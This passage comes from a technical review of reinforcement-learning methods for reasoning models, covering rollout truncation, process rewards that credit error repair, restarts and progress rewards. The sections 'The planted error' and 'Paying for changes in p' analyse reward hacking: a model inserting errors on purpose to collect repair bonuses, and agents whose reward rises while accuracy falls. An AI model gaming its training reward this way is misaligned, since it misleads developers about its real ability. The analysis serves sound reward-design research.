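Here V is the critic's estimate, r is any reward given at that step, and γ and λ control how much later steps count. Suppose γ and λ are both 1 and the critic's estimate starts at 0.3. A good question raises the estimate to 0.6, but the model then repeats itself without making progress, the estimate falls to 0.1, and the rollout fails with a reward of 0. The changes add up to 0 − 0.3, so the good question gets an advantage of −0.3 and training makes it less likely. If the sum had ended when the estimate was 0.6, the question's advantage would have been +0.3.

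Zou and colleagues turn this into a theorem. When γλ is close to 1, it predicts a negative expected advantage for an early step if

κρ > Δ / L

where κρ is the smallest average fall in the critic's estimate per step inside the trap, Δ is the number of steps from the early step to the trap, and L is the number of steps in the tail. A longer tail makes the condition easier to satisfy, as one would expect. But no rollout can satisfy it under the theorem's own assumptions. The critic's estimate lies between 0 and 1, so it can't fall by more than 1 over the L steps of the tail, and κρ can't exceed 1/L. Since Δ is at least 1, κρ never exceeds Δ/L. The cause is a loose bound in the proof, which lets every step before the trap raise the estimate by a full point. Reversed credit remains possible, as the example above shows, but the theorem doesn't establish when it happens.

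Measurements by Zou and colleagues are better support. They took failed rollouts from a fixed model trained with PPO and compared the advantages of the first 500 tokens with and without truncation. Truncation made these advantages less negative. When they raised the maximum number of turns from 6 to 15, which lengthened the useless tails of the rollouts, the early advantages became more negative.

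The benefit of truncation should also depend on what replaces the rollout's missing result. The +0.3 in the example assumes that the critic's estimate of 0.6 is used. If the truncated rollout earns 0 instead, the good question gets −0.3 again.

T3 determines when to cut a rollout and otherwise leaves training with outcome rewards unchanged. The cut rollouts probably still earn a score for the model's answer at that point. In the puzzle task, one version of the rule soon cut almost every rollout, yet the trained model's score rose from 36.5 to 39.4. If all those rollouts had earned 0, GRPO would have had almost no differences in reward to learn from.

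### What counts as a stall

Nobody can observe a language model's belief directly, so T3 tracks the set of answers that are still possible. It cuts the rollout when this set has failed to shrink by some minimum amount for k turns in a row. Zou and colleagues translated the rule into an observable sign for each of five tasks:

| Task | Sign of a stall | Turns before a cut (k) |
|---|---|---|
| GuessNumbers: find a hidden number | A guess contradicts earlier feedback | 1 |
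| CircuitDecoding: identify hidden logic circuits from a list | The number of remaining candidates doesn't fall | 3 |
| SituationPuzzles: explain a strange story | The judge replies "unknown" | 5 |
| PreferenceEstimation and MovieRecommendation: infer a user's tastes | The model's stated estimate moves away from the truth | 2 |

Counting the remaining candidates is a much more reliable test than looking for doubtful words, but a typical mathematics problem has no list of candidates. The rule for the two preference tasks needs the correct answer during training. Zou and colleagues also tried a version that doesn't need the answer and instead cuts off the rollout when the model's estimate has almost stopped changing. On PreferenceEstimation, this version scored between 44.3% and 50.7%, depending on the threshold, compared with 49.0% for the rule that uses the answer and 42.0% without truncation.

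### Results and the cost of a strict threshold

Zou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using PPO, GRPO and GSPO. GRPO and GSPO both compare rollouts within a group. T3 raised 17 of the 18 reported scores. Accuracy rose from 61.7% to 77.8% on CircuitDecoding with PPO, from 61.3% to 91.4% on GuessNumbers with GRPO, and from 14.7% to 55.7% on MovieRecommendation with GSPO. Other gains were small, such as 0.7 points on PreferenceEstimation with GRPO.

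The largest gains came with GRPO and GSPO, which have no critic, so the critic's falling estimate can't explain them. Stability may partly explain them. Without truncation, rewards tended to collapse after partial progress, and GRPO reached only 61.3% on GuessNumbers, compared with 91.6% for PPO. T3 also reduced token use. On CircuitDecoding, PPO with T3 needed 66.4% as many tokens as plain PPO to reach a reward of 0.65.

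The benefit depends heavily on how soon the rule cuts. Zou and colleagues varied k on CircuitDecoding and also tried cutting at random:

| Rule, CircuitDecoding with PPO | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No truncation | 61.7% |
| Cut after 4 stalled turns | 79.3% |
| Cut after 3 stalled turns | 77.8% |
| Cut after 2 stalled turns | 69.2% |
| Cut at random, 10% chance per step | 69.0% |
| Cut at random, 20% chance per step | 57.5% |
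| Cut at random, 50% chance per step | 13.2% |

Cutting after two stalled turns instead of four lowered the score by ten points and did no better than mild random cutting. It still beat the baseline without truncation, and only heavy random cutting scored below that baseline. With a 50% chance of cutting at each step, the model finished barely above its 12.5% score from before training. Waiting too long also removes the benefit. On PreferenceEstimation, cutting only after seven bad turns gave exactly the baseline score.

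A version of T3 that adjusted its threshold during training scored below the baseline at one setting, even though it used a real stall signal. It cut a rollout when the model's recent changes of estimate were small compared with those in other current rollouts. At the strictest setting, which counted anything below the 90th percentile as small, PreferenceEstimation accuracy was 39.7%, compared with 42.0% for plain PPO. With 300 test cases, each score has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so this loss could be chance. Accuracy was 44.3% with the threshold at the 40th percentile, 60.3% at the 60th and 43.7% at the 80th. Test-set noise is unlikely to produce a 16-point spike, so either the method is extremely sensitive to its threshold or results vary widely between training runs.

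In a separate test of false cuts, Zou and colleagues cut some successful rollouts at the third turn and found that the advantages of the early steps fell as the share of cut rollouts rose. They also prove that a longer window makes false cuts exponentially less likely. The proof assumes that a model outside the trap makes some minimum progress on every step and that measurement errors are independent from step to step. A model that makes no progress for ten turns and then finds the right question violates the first assumption, because it was never trapped.

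### ESPO and the regret of an unlikely token

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ESPO*, apply truncation to ordinary mathematical reasoning, where there is no environment to question. Their method adds a stopping rule to PPO and uses only numbers that PPO already produces. For each token, it computes a regret:

gₜ = log(probability of the model's top choice) − log(probability of the token it sampled)

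The regret is 0 when the model samples its top choice. If the top choice had a probability of 0.6 and the sampled token 0.1, the regret is log 6, or about 1.79. ESPO rescales this value by its recent mean and standard deviation and keeps a running average, zₜ = 0.9·zₜ₋₁ + 0.1·g̃ₜ, where g̃ₜ is the rescaled regret. It stops the rollout when

zₜ > β · max(V, 0.2)

V is again the critic's estimate of success, so a rollout with a higher V may accumulate more regret before the system stops it. With β at 2, for example, the limit is 1.6 when V is 0.8 and 0.4 when V is 0.1. The system adjusts β during training to keep the share of stopped rollouts near 25%, and it doesn't stop any rollouts until the critic's estimates have settled.

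A stopped rollout receives a reward of −1 at its last token. If a wrong final answer receives 0, as in the right-or-wrong scoring that Li and colleagues give as an example, a stopped rollout receives a lower reward than one that finishes with a wrong answer.

Although Li and colleagues call z a cumulative regret, it mostly reflects recent tokens. With a factor of 0.9, the last 20 tokens carry about 88% of the weight. ESPO therefore responds to a burst of unlikely tokens when the critic is pessimistic, and not to a model that has repeated itself for thousands of words. The LoopBench study found that once a loop has begun, the next token becomes almost certain, so regret falls close to 0. Li and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that a model which is confidently wrong produces little regret. Regret also depends partly on chance, because random sampling sometimes picks an unlikely token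 in the middle of sound reasoning.

### Does a gap of one point exceed noise?

Li and colleagues trained two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The larger one scored 46.28% on AIME 2024 with ESPO and 45.25% with plain PPO. Each score comes from 960 attempts, 32 on each of the 30 problems, so the gap amounts to about 10 attempts.

The 1.03-point gap between ESPO and PPO on AIME is too small to distinguish them. If every attempt were an independent coin flip, each score would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the difference between them would have one of about 2.3. The real sampling error is smaller, because a model solves some problems nearly every time and others almost never, but it would have to be less than a quarter as large for the gap to reach two standard errors. Training runs also vary by chance, and Li and colleagues report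 no repeated runs or error bars.

The MATH-500 results are better evidence, with ESPO scoring 87.42% and PPO 85.43%. Across 16,000 attempts, the standard error of that difference is at most about 0.4 points, so sampling luck can't account for it, though variation between training runs still could. ESPO also beat PPO on AMC 2023, another mathematics competition, by 85.83% to 82.94%. With the smaller model, ESPO again beat PPO on all three benchmarks, although DAPO did slightly better than ESPO on AIME.

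The saving in tokens is much larger than the gain in accuracy. Over 500 training steps, the 7-billion-parameter model generated 839 million tokens with ESPO and 1,072 million with PPO, a reduction of 22%. The reduction for the smaller model was 13%. Li and colleagues don't say how this affects training time. Each training step has to wait for its slowest rollouts, so training time may change by more or less than the token count, depending on whether the rule stops those rollouts. Gholipour and colleagues recommend measuring the total resources needed to reach a given quality. They found that only 12 of the 80 methods they compared had reported savings both in the work that learning requires and in the resources used to carry it out.

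Li and colleagues also removed parts of ESPO one at a time:

| Version, 7-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 45.3% | 1,072 |
| Full ESPO | 46.3% | 839 |
| Regret only, no critic | 44.8% | 1,087 |
| No waiting for the critic to settle | 44.2% | 858 |
| Critic only, no regret | 44.0% | 1,090 |
| No penalty for stopped rollouts | 43.7% | 902 |
| Random stops at the same rate | 42.4% | 856 |

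Li and colleagues emphasise that full ESPO scored 3.9 points higher than random stopping, which suggests that it matters where a rollout is stopped. But every reduced version of ESPO scored below plain PPO. Either ESPO works only with all its components, or differences of a point or two on this benchmark mean little, including the full method's lead over PPO.

To measure how often ESPO stops rollouts that would have ended correctly, Li and colleagues marked where it would have stopped and let the rollouts finish. For the smaller model, they report an average false-positive rate of 2.7%, which they describe in one place as a share of all rollouts and in another as a share of the correct ones. If it is a share of all rollouts, about one in nine stops would have cut off a correct attempt, since ESPO stopped a quarter of rollouts. The rate also doesn't separate attempts that recovered late from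 correct ones that merely contained some unlikely words.

### Precog-RM and predicted outcomes

Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, work with agents that use tools over many turns, such as a customer-service agent that looks up orders and issues refunds. Their predictor, Precog-RM, converts each action and each response from the environment into a vector that represents its meaning. A small network combines these into one vector for the rollout so far. Precog-RM then compares that vector with the average for earlier successes on the same task and the average for earlier failures. If the distances are d₁ to the successes and d₀ to the failures, the predicted chance of success is

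p = e^(−d₁) / (e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₀))

For example, distances of 1 and 2 give a prediction of 73%. The comparison stays within one task, so Precog-RM can't do well just by detecting which tasks are hard. On complete τ²-Bench rollouts, its within-task AUROC was between 0.925 and 0.950.

During GRPO training, Precog-RM stops a rollout when p rises above a threshold θ or falls below 1 − θ. The rollout then receives the predicted outcome as its reward, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Unlike T3 and ESPO, Precog-RM can therefore stop a rollout because it is going well. Another setting makes some rollouts in each group run to completion regardless of the prediction, so that they receive their true reward.

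Gill and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the retail tasks of τ²-Bench, with groups of 16 and three training runs per setting. Qwen3-8B solved 20.8% of the test tasks before training. In the "rolling" settings, Precog-RM learned what success looks like from rollouts completed in the same training run. In the "permanent" settings, it started with rollouts a larger model had produced beforehand.

| Earlier rollouts | Threshold θ | Forced completions per 16 | Training compute saved | Test tasks solved (mean ± standard deviation) |
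|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | – | 16 | – | 35.0 ± 3.6% |
| Rolling | 0.8 | 4 | 10.1% | 35.6 ± 2.1% |
| Rolling | 0.7 | 4 | 25.3% | 32.2 ± 2.8% |
| Rolling | 0.7 | 0 | 35.5% | 32.8 ± 6.1% |
| Rolling | 0.65 | 0 | 43.0% | 30.8 ± 3.0% |
| Permanent | 0.8 | 0 | 47.3% | 31.9 ± 3.7% |
| Permanent | 0.7 | 0 | 63.0% | 28.3 ± 3.4% |

Only the two rolling settings at 0.7 isolate the effect of forced completions. Forcing four rollouts to finish reduced the compute saving by ten percentage points without improving the average score, which was 32.2% compared with 32.8%. The spread between runs was less than half as wide, which would make sense if true rewards steadied training, but with three runs per setting, this difference could easily be due to chance. The conservative setting at 0.8 matched plain GRPO. Since it differs from the next row only in its threshold, the results suggest that a more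 cautious threshold mattered more than forced completions.

Gill and colleagues call the setting that saved 47.3% comparable to the baseline because its average lies within one standard deviation. The average is still 3.1 points lower, which is about a fifth of the gain from training. The standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so these runs are compatible both with no loss and with a loss of several points.

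They also report that rewards during training stayed close to the baseline, and conclude that predicted rewards don't bias the advantages. This is weak evidence, because the average reward can stay the same while the predictor scores some failures as successes and just as many successes as failures. GRPO would then reinforce the wrong rollouts, even though the group's rewards looked normal.

### Text signals and probability signals

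ESPO uses the token probabilities and the critic's estimate, not the meaning of the text. T3 and Precog-RM do use text, but mainly the model's questions and actions and the environment's replies. Precog-RM leaves out the reasoning trace. For one model on τ²-Bench, Gill and colleagues tested whether the trace would help simpler predictors. Actions and replies alone gave an AUROC of 0.910, the reasoning alone gave 0.886, and all three together gave 0.906. The trace contained information about the outcome, but the actions and replies already supplied it.

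Reading a model's probabilities takes almost no extra compute, because the model already calculates them to generate text. But they change as training changes the model, so ESPO has to keep rescaling its regret. Text signals transfer more easily between models. Precog-RM could score rollouts from models it hadn't seen in training, although it failed on unfamiliar kinds of task. Precog-RM also has to convert every action and reply into a vector, so the rolling settings at first used at least as much compute as plain GRPO.

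The two kinds of signal also miss different problems. Regret doesn't detect loops written in fluent text. Zou and colleagues tested a text rule that cuts a rollout when a new question closely resembles an earlier one. Rewording a repeated question might get around that rule, but it wouldn't change the candidate count in CircuitDecoding, because new wording doesn't rule out any circuits. A model could evade ESPO by becoming more confident in whatever it writes. Li and colleagues checked for this and found that the model's choices stayed more varied under ESPO than under PPO, so it didn't happen in their training runs.

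### When stopping punishes a recovery

All of these rules will sometimes stop a rollout that would have succeeded. For example, suppose 6 rollouts in a group of 16 would reach the right answer, four directly and two after a long period of confusion. A detector stops those two, along with four that would have failed. If a correct answer earns 1 and all other rollouts earn 0, the group's mean reward falls from 6/16, or 0.375, to 4/16, or 0.25.

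Under GRPO, the two recoveries would have had an advantage of +1.29, but mistakenly stopping them gives them −0.58, the same as any failure. The training data contains only the part before the cut, so the update discourages the confused stretch along with any good ideas in it, and cannot reinforce the repair. Stopping them also raises the advantage of the four direct successes from +1.29 to +1.73. Over many updates, this would train the model to produce attempts that look tidy from the start.

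The table compares several ways of treating the six stopped rollouts. In the row for forced completions, the system picks four of the 16 rollouts at random before generation begins, and the values are averages over all possible picks.

| Treatment of stopped rollouts | Mean reward | Direct successes (4) | Late recoveries (2) | Stopped failures (4) | Other failures (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stopping | 0.375 | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
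| Reward of 0 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Reward of −1 | −0.125 | +1.44 | −1.12 | −1.12 | +0.16 |
| Reward of 0, four forced completions | 0.281 | +1.61 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −0.63 |
| Left out of the update | 0.40 | +1.22 | none | none | −0.82 |

ESPO trains with PPO and gives stopped rollouts a reward of −1. In GRPO, these penalties would pull the group's mean reward below 0, so a rollout that finished with a wrong answer would score above average, and training would reinforce it. Li and colleagues suggest that their stopping rule could be combined with other ways of estimating the advantage, but the penalty would need to change.

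The detector in this example is barely better than stopping rollouts at random, since a third of the rollouts it stops would have succeeded, compared with 37.5% of the whole group. ESPO's reported error rate of 2.7% is much lower. Even if that refers to all rollouts, it is fewer than one false cut in two groups of 16. Precog-RM's error rate is closer to the example's. In tests on unfamiliar τ²-Bench tasks with a threshold of 0.8, it stopped 69% of rollouts and predicted the outcome correctly for 74% of those. In a group of 16, that would be about 11 stops and 3 wrong predictions, and some of the wrong predictions would be failures that it scored as successes.

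Forcing four of the 16 rollouts to finish undoes only part of the damage. Each recovery has a one-in-four chance of being among the four, and the four include neither recovery in 55% of groups, one in 40%, and both in 5%. A recovery's advantage is then close to 0 on average, so training no longer clearly discourages recoveries but doesn't encourage them either. When a recovery does finish, its trace includes the repair, and training reinforces that repair strongly. Protecting every recovery would require all 16 rollouts to finish, which would eliminate the saving.

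Leaving the stopped rollouts out of the update, which practitioners call masking, prevents the false penalty. But it excludes the four stopped failures along with the recoveries, so training no longer discourages real confusion cycles, and the model could get stuck more and more often without lowering its reward. Microsoft ran into this problem when it excluded overlong rollouts while training its mathematics agent, rStar2-Agent. Masking also makes the model look better than it is, because the detector removes failures slightly more often than successes. In the example, the mean reward is 0.40 instead of 0.375.

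A designer could also use the forced completions to correct the estimate with a standard technique from survey sampling. Each forced rollout that the detector would have stopped counts four times, and the rollouts actually stopped are left out. The estimated mean reward is then right on average, at 0.375, but in any single group it would be 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, depending on how many of the recoveries were among the four forced rollouts.

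## Rewarding the repair of an error

A stopping rule can at best let a rollout continue while the model recovers from an error. To reinforce the repair, training needs a score that falls when the model makes a mistake and rises when the model fixes it. Many process reward models can't provide such a score because they treat all reasoning after the first error as invalid.

### Why a first-error score can't credit a repair

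Part of the problem is the data. In PRM800K, a large public set of human judgements on the steps of mathematical solutions, the labels stop at the first error, so later repairs go unlabelled. Some formulas build in the same assumption. Conditional reward modelling, or CRM, estimates for each step the probability h that the first error occurs there. The probability that the reasoning is still valid after T steps is then

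S = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T)

No factor is greater than 1, so S can never rise. If S is 0.9 and the next step has h = 0.6, S falls to 0.36, and even a flawless correction, with h = 0, leaves it at 0.36.

### Break and repair probabilities

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, let the score recover. Their method, RSP, treats the reasoning at any point as either valid or broken. "Valid" means that the argument the model currently relies on contains no unresolved error, so a mistake that the model has already corrected doesn't count. Each step has a probability a of breaking valid reasoning and a probability b of repairing broken reasoning. If p is the probability that the reasoning was valid before the step, then afterwards it is

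p_new = (1 − a) · p + b · (1 − p)

Suppose p is 0.9 and the model takes a step that is probably a mistake, with a = 0.6 and b = 0.05. Then p falls to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.365. The next step fixes the mistake, with a = 0.05 and b = 0.7, and p rises to 0.95 × 0.365 + 0.7 × 0.635 = 0.791.

A language model, Qwen3-4B by default, reads the trace, and two small networks estimate a and b from its hidden states before and after each step. Gan and colleagues trained the system on a fifth of PRM800K, mixed with three times as many traces labelled only by whether the final answer was correct. Wherever a label exists, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability RSP gave to the labelled state. The final p depends on every earlier a and b, so when a correct answer follows an apparent mistake, training pushes b up somewhere between the two. RSP must therefore learn about repairs largely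 from final answers, without labels showing where the repairs happened.

To test what RSP had learned, Gan and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, label about 10,000 pairs of steps. RSP generally gave higher values of b to steps that repaired an error than to steps that left one in place. But a high b alone doesn't identify a repair. The update can also be written as p_new = b + κ · p, where κ = 1 − a − b measures how much the previous state matters. In the trained system, the median κ was only 0.092. A sound step with that κ and a = 0.05 would have a b of about 0.86, even if there was nothing to repair. A recovery detector built on RSP should use b · (1 − p), the probability that the step turned broken reasoning into valid reasoning. This is 0.44 for the repair in the example, but only 0.09 for the sound step at p = 0.9.

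### RSP as a training reward

Gan and colleagues used RSP both to choose among candidate solutions and as a reward in reinforcement learning. In training, they used it only when all eight rollouts on a problem were wrong. Each token then received the normalised p of its own step, with nothing added from later steps. If at least one rollout was correct, they used only the outcome reward.

They trained another Qwen3-4B as the policy, on 8,000 mathematics problems. The comparison includes reward models trained on step labels alone, a version of CRM that also learns from final answers, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was trained on far more step-labelled data.

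| Training signal | AIME | Average of five other benchmarks | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.3% | 66.3% | 59.2% |
| Plain GRPO | 23.3% | 70.9% | 63.0% |
| Step labels only | 16.7% | 67.4% | 59.0% |
| CRM with final answers | 23.3% | 68.6% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 31.1% | 69.7% | 63.3% |
| RSP | 38.9% | 70.7% | 65.4% |

RSP's lead over plain GRPO comes entirely from AIME. On the other five benchmarks combined, plain GRPO was slightly ahead. Most of the other reward models made training worse than using no step rewards, so a poor signal in groups where every answer is wrong can be worse than no signal.

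When Gan and colleagues fixed b at zero, so that the score could never recover, the overall average fell to 63.2%, almost the same as with plain GRPO. This is the most direct evidence that modelling repair helps a training reward. But with b at zero, one false alarm lowers the score for the rest of the trace, so the repair term may help mainly by letting RSP recover from its own false alarms.

### Starting again

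A model may sometimes do better to abandon a bad start than to repair it. In *Re²*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) cut wrong solutions at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their length and had the model continue from each point. For most of these solutions, continuing from the first 20% was already markedly less likely to succeed than starting from scratch. Selecting solutions that had failed probably exaggerates the difference, but the result suggests that training a model to restart could be useful.

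Their method, Re², allows the model to state that it would be better to redo the question, at which point the attempt ends. For each problem, the model writes eight solutions, and the system cuts each at a random point in its first 80%. The model then continues eight times from every cut. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. A restart earns an estimate of the success rate of a new attempt:

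r = P(correct) · (1 − P(restart)^R) / (1 − P(restart))

The probabilities come from the 56 continuations of the other seven beginnings. R, the maximum number of rounds, is 5. If half of those continuations are correct and a quarter restart, r is about 0.67. Restarting is then the better choice whenever finishing from the current point would succeed less than 67% of the time.

Each advantage is calculated relative only to other continuations of the same beginning. If two of eight continuations are correct, four are wrong and two restart with r = 0.67, the advantages are +1.35, −0.96 and +0.58, respectively. The model therefore learns to restart when it would probably fail, but training still reinforces correct answers more strongly.

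Training raised the share of restarts from 0.5% to over 30%. Wang and colleagues compared Re² with DAPO using the same number of generated training tokens. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 41.7% to 47.5% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model and from 55.9% to 60.5% for a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Three other models gained between 2.7 and 5.5 points. On AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 8.6% to 21.2%.

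These scores make Re² look somewhat better than it is, because each restart gives the model another attempt before its answer counts. Wang and colleagues also compared the methods at equal numbers of samples, counting each restart as a sample and taking a majority vote. Re² did better with more than 64 samples but could do worse with few, because restarts left fewer answers to vote on. Generating rollouts also took 11% longer with Re².

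Wang and colleagues read samples and found that early in training, restarts followed superficial signs, such as excessive length or frequent switching between ideas. Later restarts had more to do with whether the approach was sound. Because the reward didn't include a definition of confusion, the model could learn which signs predicted failure. On problems that the starting model could never solve, Re² almost always restarted. GRPO's normalisation may contribute to this. In a group with seven wrong answers and one restart, the restart gets an advantage of +2.65 whether r is 0.67 or 0.02.

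### The planted error

Suppose a detector adds 0.2 to the reward for each recovery it finds. A correct solution then earns 1.0 without mistakes and 1.2 with a planted error and its repair. The model can learn to insert errors without planning to. Some rollouts will contain a trivial slip and a quick fix by chance, and training will make such slips more common because those rollouts earn more.

A common remedy for rewards of this kind is to give the bonus only for correct answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends this after a training run in which an agent earned separate points for desirable behaviours, and its total reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Wrong answers then earn no bonus, but the model can still earn it by planting errors in answers that end up correct. Planting errors increases its average reward as long as it keeps more than about 83% (1/1.2) of its normal success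 rate. A model that normally solves 90% of problems would earn more by planting errors if it still solved more than 75%.

Reasoning models can probably meet that condition. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted false facts, faulty steps and irrelevant text into correct traces by nine open models. The models usually still reached the right answer, and larger models did so more reliably. Errors that a model chose for itself could be even easier to fix. The main drawback was that irrelevant or misleading insertions could make a trace more than three times as long, but an outcome reward doesn't penalize length.

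### Paying for changes in p

Potential-based shaping rewards changes in a score, so a model that deliberately makes an error loses reward first and then has to regain it through the repair. In the RSP example, the error lowers p by 0.535 and the repair raises it by only 0.426, for a net change of −0.109.

The table compares this with two simpler rewards. Every trace starts at p = 0.9 and has two more steps. Changes in p carry a weight of 0.2. Sound steps use a = 0.05 and b = 0.7, and the step that fails to repair the error uses a = b = 0.05.

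| Trace | Final p | Bonus of 0.2 per recovery | All changes in p | Only rises in p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sound steps, correct answer | 0.931 | 1.000 | 1.006 | 1.006 |
| Error and repair, correct answer | 0.791 | 1.200 | 0.978 | 1.085 |
| Error without repair, wrong answer | 0.379 | 0 | −0.104 | 0.003 |

A model can gain reward by planting an error and then repairing it, both under the flat bonus and when the reward counts only rises. A designer who wants to encourage progress without punishing mistakes might well count only rises, which would reintroduce the problem.

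Detector errors distort this total less than they distort a flat bonus. If RSP misses the planted error, p stays near 0.9, and the repair can then raise it by at most about 0.1. A detector that adds 0.2 whenever it finds a phrase like "wait, that's wrong" has no such limit.

### What GRPO does to the protection

If each rollout receives one total reward, GRPO cancels any shaping term that resets the final potential to zero. Without that reset, the changes in p add a small bonus for a high final p, which normalisation can make large.

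In an example group of four correct rollouts, three are clean and one contains a repaired error. Each clean rollout gets a reward of 1.006 and an advantage of +0.58, while the repaired one gets a reward of 0.978 and an advantage of −1.73. Planting an error is not rewarded here, but an honest recovery is penalized as heavily as the only wrong answer in a group of four. The result also depends on a fine distinction by the detector. If RSP rated the end of the repaired trace at 0.94 instead of 0.791, just above the ratings of the clean traces, its advantage would be +1.73, exactly as with the flat bonus. Without division by the standard deviation, the original advantages would be only +0.007 and −0.021.

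Crediting each step separately is more promising. *DeepSeekMath* credits each step with its own score and the scores of later steps. Under this rule, the planted error gets −0.109 before normalisation and the repair gets +0.426, so training could reinforce repairs without rewarding errors.

Normalisation weakens this protection too. Dividing by the standard deviation scales the loss and the gain equally, but subtracting the group's average change shifts every step's reward by the same amount. Suppose p typically falls by 0.6 over ten steps in a group of failed rollouts. The average change is −0.06 per step, so subtracting it adds 0.06 to each step. A planted error and its repair add two steps, which gain 0.12 and turn the net loss of 0.109 into a small net gain. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes the more general point that normalised GRPO doesn't usually follow the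 gradient of the expected reward.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* reports the closest experimental test, in which agents were rewarded for changes in how accurately they predicted their next observation. All eleven runs that kept this reward and divided by the standard deviation collapsed. In a simulated household, the agents' predictions became almost perfect while their success rate fell to nearly zero. Reducing the reward's weight from 0.1 to 0.01 didn't help. Removing only the division restored success to the level of ordinary training, but not above it. The agents could increase this reward by staying in predictable situations, which isn't possible with RSP, so the results are stronger evidence of a problem with GRPO than of how repair rewards would perform.

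Step-level credit also depends on when the detector registers an error. Suppose RSP doesn't detect a mistake until the model flags it, so p falls from 0.9 to 0.88 at the mistake and to 0.40 at the flag, then rises to 0.80 after the fix. If each step is rewarded only for its own change in p, the mistake gets −0.02 and the sentence that flags it gets −0.48. Training would then discourage the model from flagging its errors. Rewarding each step for its own change plus all later changes reduces the problem, since the mistake then gets −0.10, the flag −0.08 and the fix +0.40.

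Gan and colleagues rewarded each step for the level of p, not the change in p. The tokens of a planted error get a low score, and the later repair doesn't make up for it. This gives some protection against planting errors, although the repair gets a smaller reward than a sound step in a trace that never went wrong.

### Has anyone rewarded recovery directly?

A limited search found no published training run that directly rewards a detected pattern of confusion followed by recovery in a reasoning trace. The prediction that such a bonus would give models an incentive to plant errors therefore rests on the arithmetic rather than on observation. Several similar experiments instead reward a corrected answer that software can check.

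In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) have a model answer a question, argue against its own answer, judge that argument and then answer again. The model receives a reward of 1 for a correct first answer, 0.4 for judging the argument correctly and 1 for a correct final answer. The reward for the final answer doubles when both the first answer and the opposing argument were wrong, because the model then has to find the right answer for itself. The model loses 0.5 if it abandons a correct answer or rejects a valid correction.

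A model that answers correctly, rejects a bad argument and keeps its answer earns a reward of 2.4. A model that starts with a wrong answer earns 1.4 if it accepts a good correction, and 2.4 if it rejects a wrong argument and still finds the right answer. Correcting an error can therefore earn as much as being right from the start, but never more. Without the credit for the first answer, a model that was right from the start would earn only 1.4, and a model could earn more by starting with a wrong answer.

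Abbasloo and Cheng report that their training did not reduce first-answer accuracy. Across eleven outside challengers, the trained Qwen3-8B gave up correct answers 25.3 percentage points less often than ordinarily trained versions, and Gemma-2 9B 36.1 points less often. These figures measure resistance to bad arguments more than repair. Abbasloo and Cheng also found that training on final correctness alone increasingly produced rollouts in which the model abandoned a correct answer and then recovered it, so this pattern can develop without a recovery bonus.

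In *Learning to Correct*, Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2026) give a model several attempts at a problem and tell it after each one whether it passed. Rewarding each attempt for its own success favours the first attempt too strongly, because a failure there can still lead to a later success. They therefore multiply each attempt's weight by the estimated chance that all later attempts fail. With two attempts and a 40% success rate on the second, the first gets a weight of 0.6 and the second gets 1. On a mathematics benchmark, this produced the highest success rate within two attempts, mainly by improving the second attempt. The model also used slightly more attempts than under the simpler weighting, which means its first attempt failed slightly more often.

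Other methods remove the incentive to plant errors by giving the model a mistake to fix and training only what follows. *ScRPO* (2025) gives the model its own earlier wrong solutions and, when the new answer is correct, reinforces only the text of its reflection. *Self-ReSET* (2026) does something similar for safety, starting rollouts from unsafe reasoning the model produced earlier and rewarding a return to safe reasoning. These rollouts can't add new examples to the stored set of unsafe reasoning. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) uses supervised training instead, and excludes the faulty beginning from the loss so the model doesn't learn to reproduce it. The source of the mistakes may matter, since *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that artificial errors did not teach models to correct themselves.

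A recovery bonus would also have to improve on what ordinary reinforcement learning already achieves. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) gave two versions of an agent the same 191 partial rollouts, each containing a failed tool call. The version trained with reinforcement learning corrected the call in its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the version without it.

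## Rewarding progress toward the answer

Repairing an error is only one of many ways a trace can get closer to a solution. For most training problems the developer knows the correct answer, and three recent methods use it to check how close the model has come at several points in the trace. DASH compares the model's intermediate answers with the correct one. RePro tracks the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Progressive confidence shaping interrupts the model and prompts it for its current answer.

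These methods don't need a separate judge or labels for individual steps during training. Like an outcome reward, they need a checkable answer, but they can also distinguish between two failed rollouts if one came closer to that answer than the other.

### Right answers that the model abandons

Reasoning models often state an answer, such as "the answer is 279", before they have finished thinking. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai et al., 2026) calls these statements answer commitments. Answer drift occurs when a model commits to the right answer but ends with a wrong one. Plain GRPO then penalises the whole rollout, including the reasoning that found the right answer.

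They first compared traces of similar length. They sorted 960 traces on AIME 2024 problems by Nemotron-4B, an open Nvidia model, into five groups by word count, then used simple text patterns to count signs of unproductive reflection. In the shortest group, wrong traces recomputed numbers 14.6 times per 100 words and correct ones 4.9 times. In the next group, the rates were 9.9 and 5.2, and a gap remained in every group but the longest. Hedging was about equally common in correct and wrong traces, and abandoned approaches and contradictions were rare per 100 words in both. The extra unproductive reflection in wrong traces of similar length is therefore mostly repeated arithmetic. Bulut's objection still applies, because a problem with heavy arithmetic could produce both repeated numbers and wrong answers.

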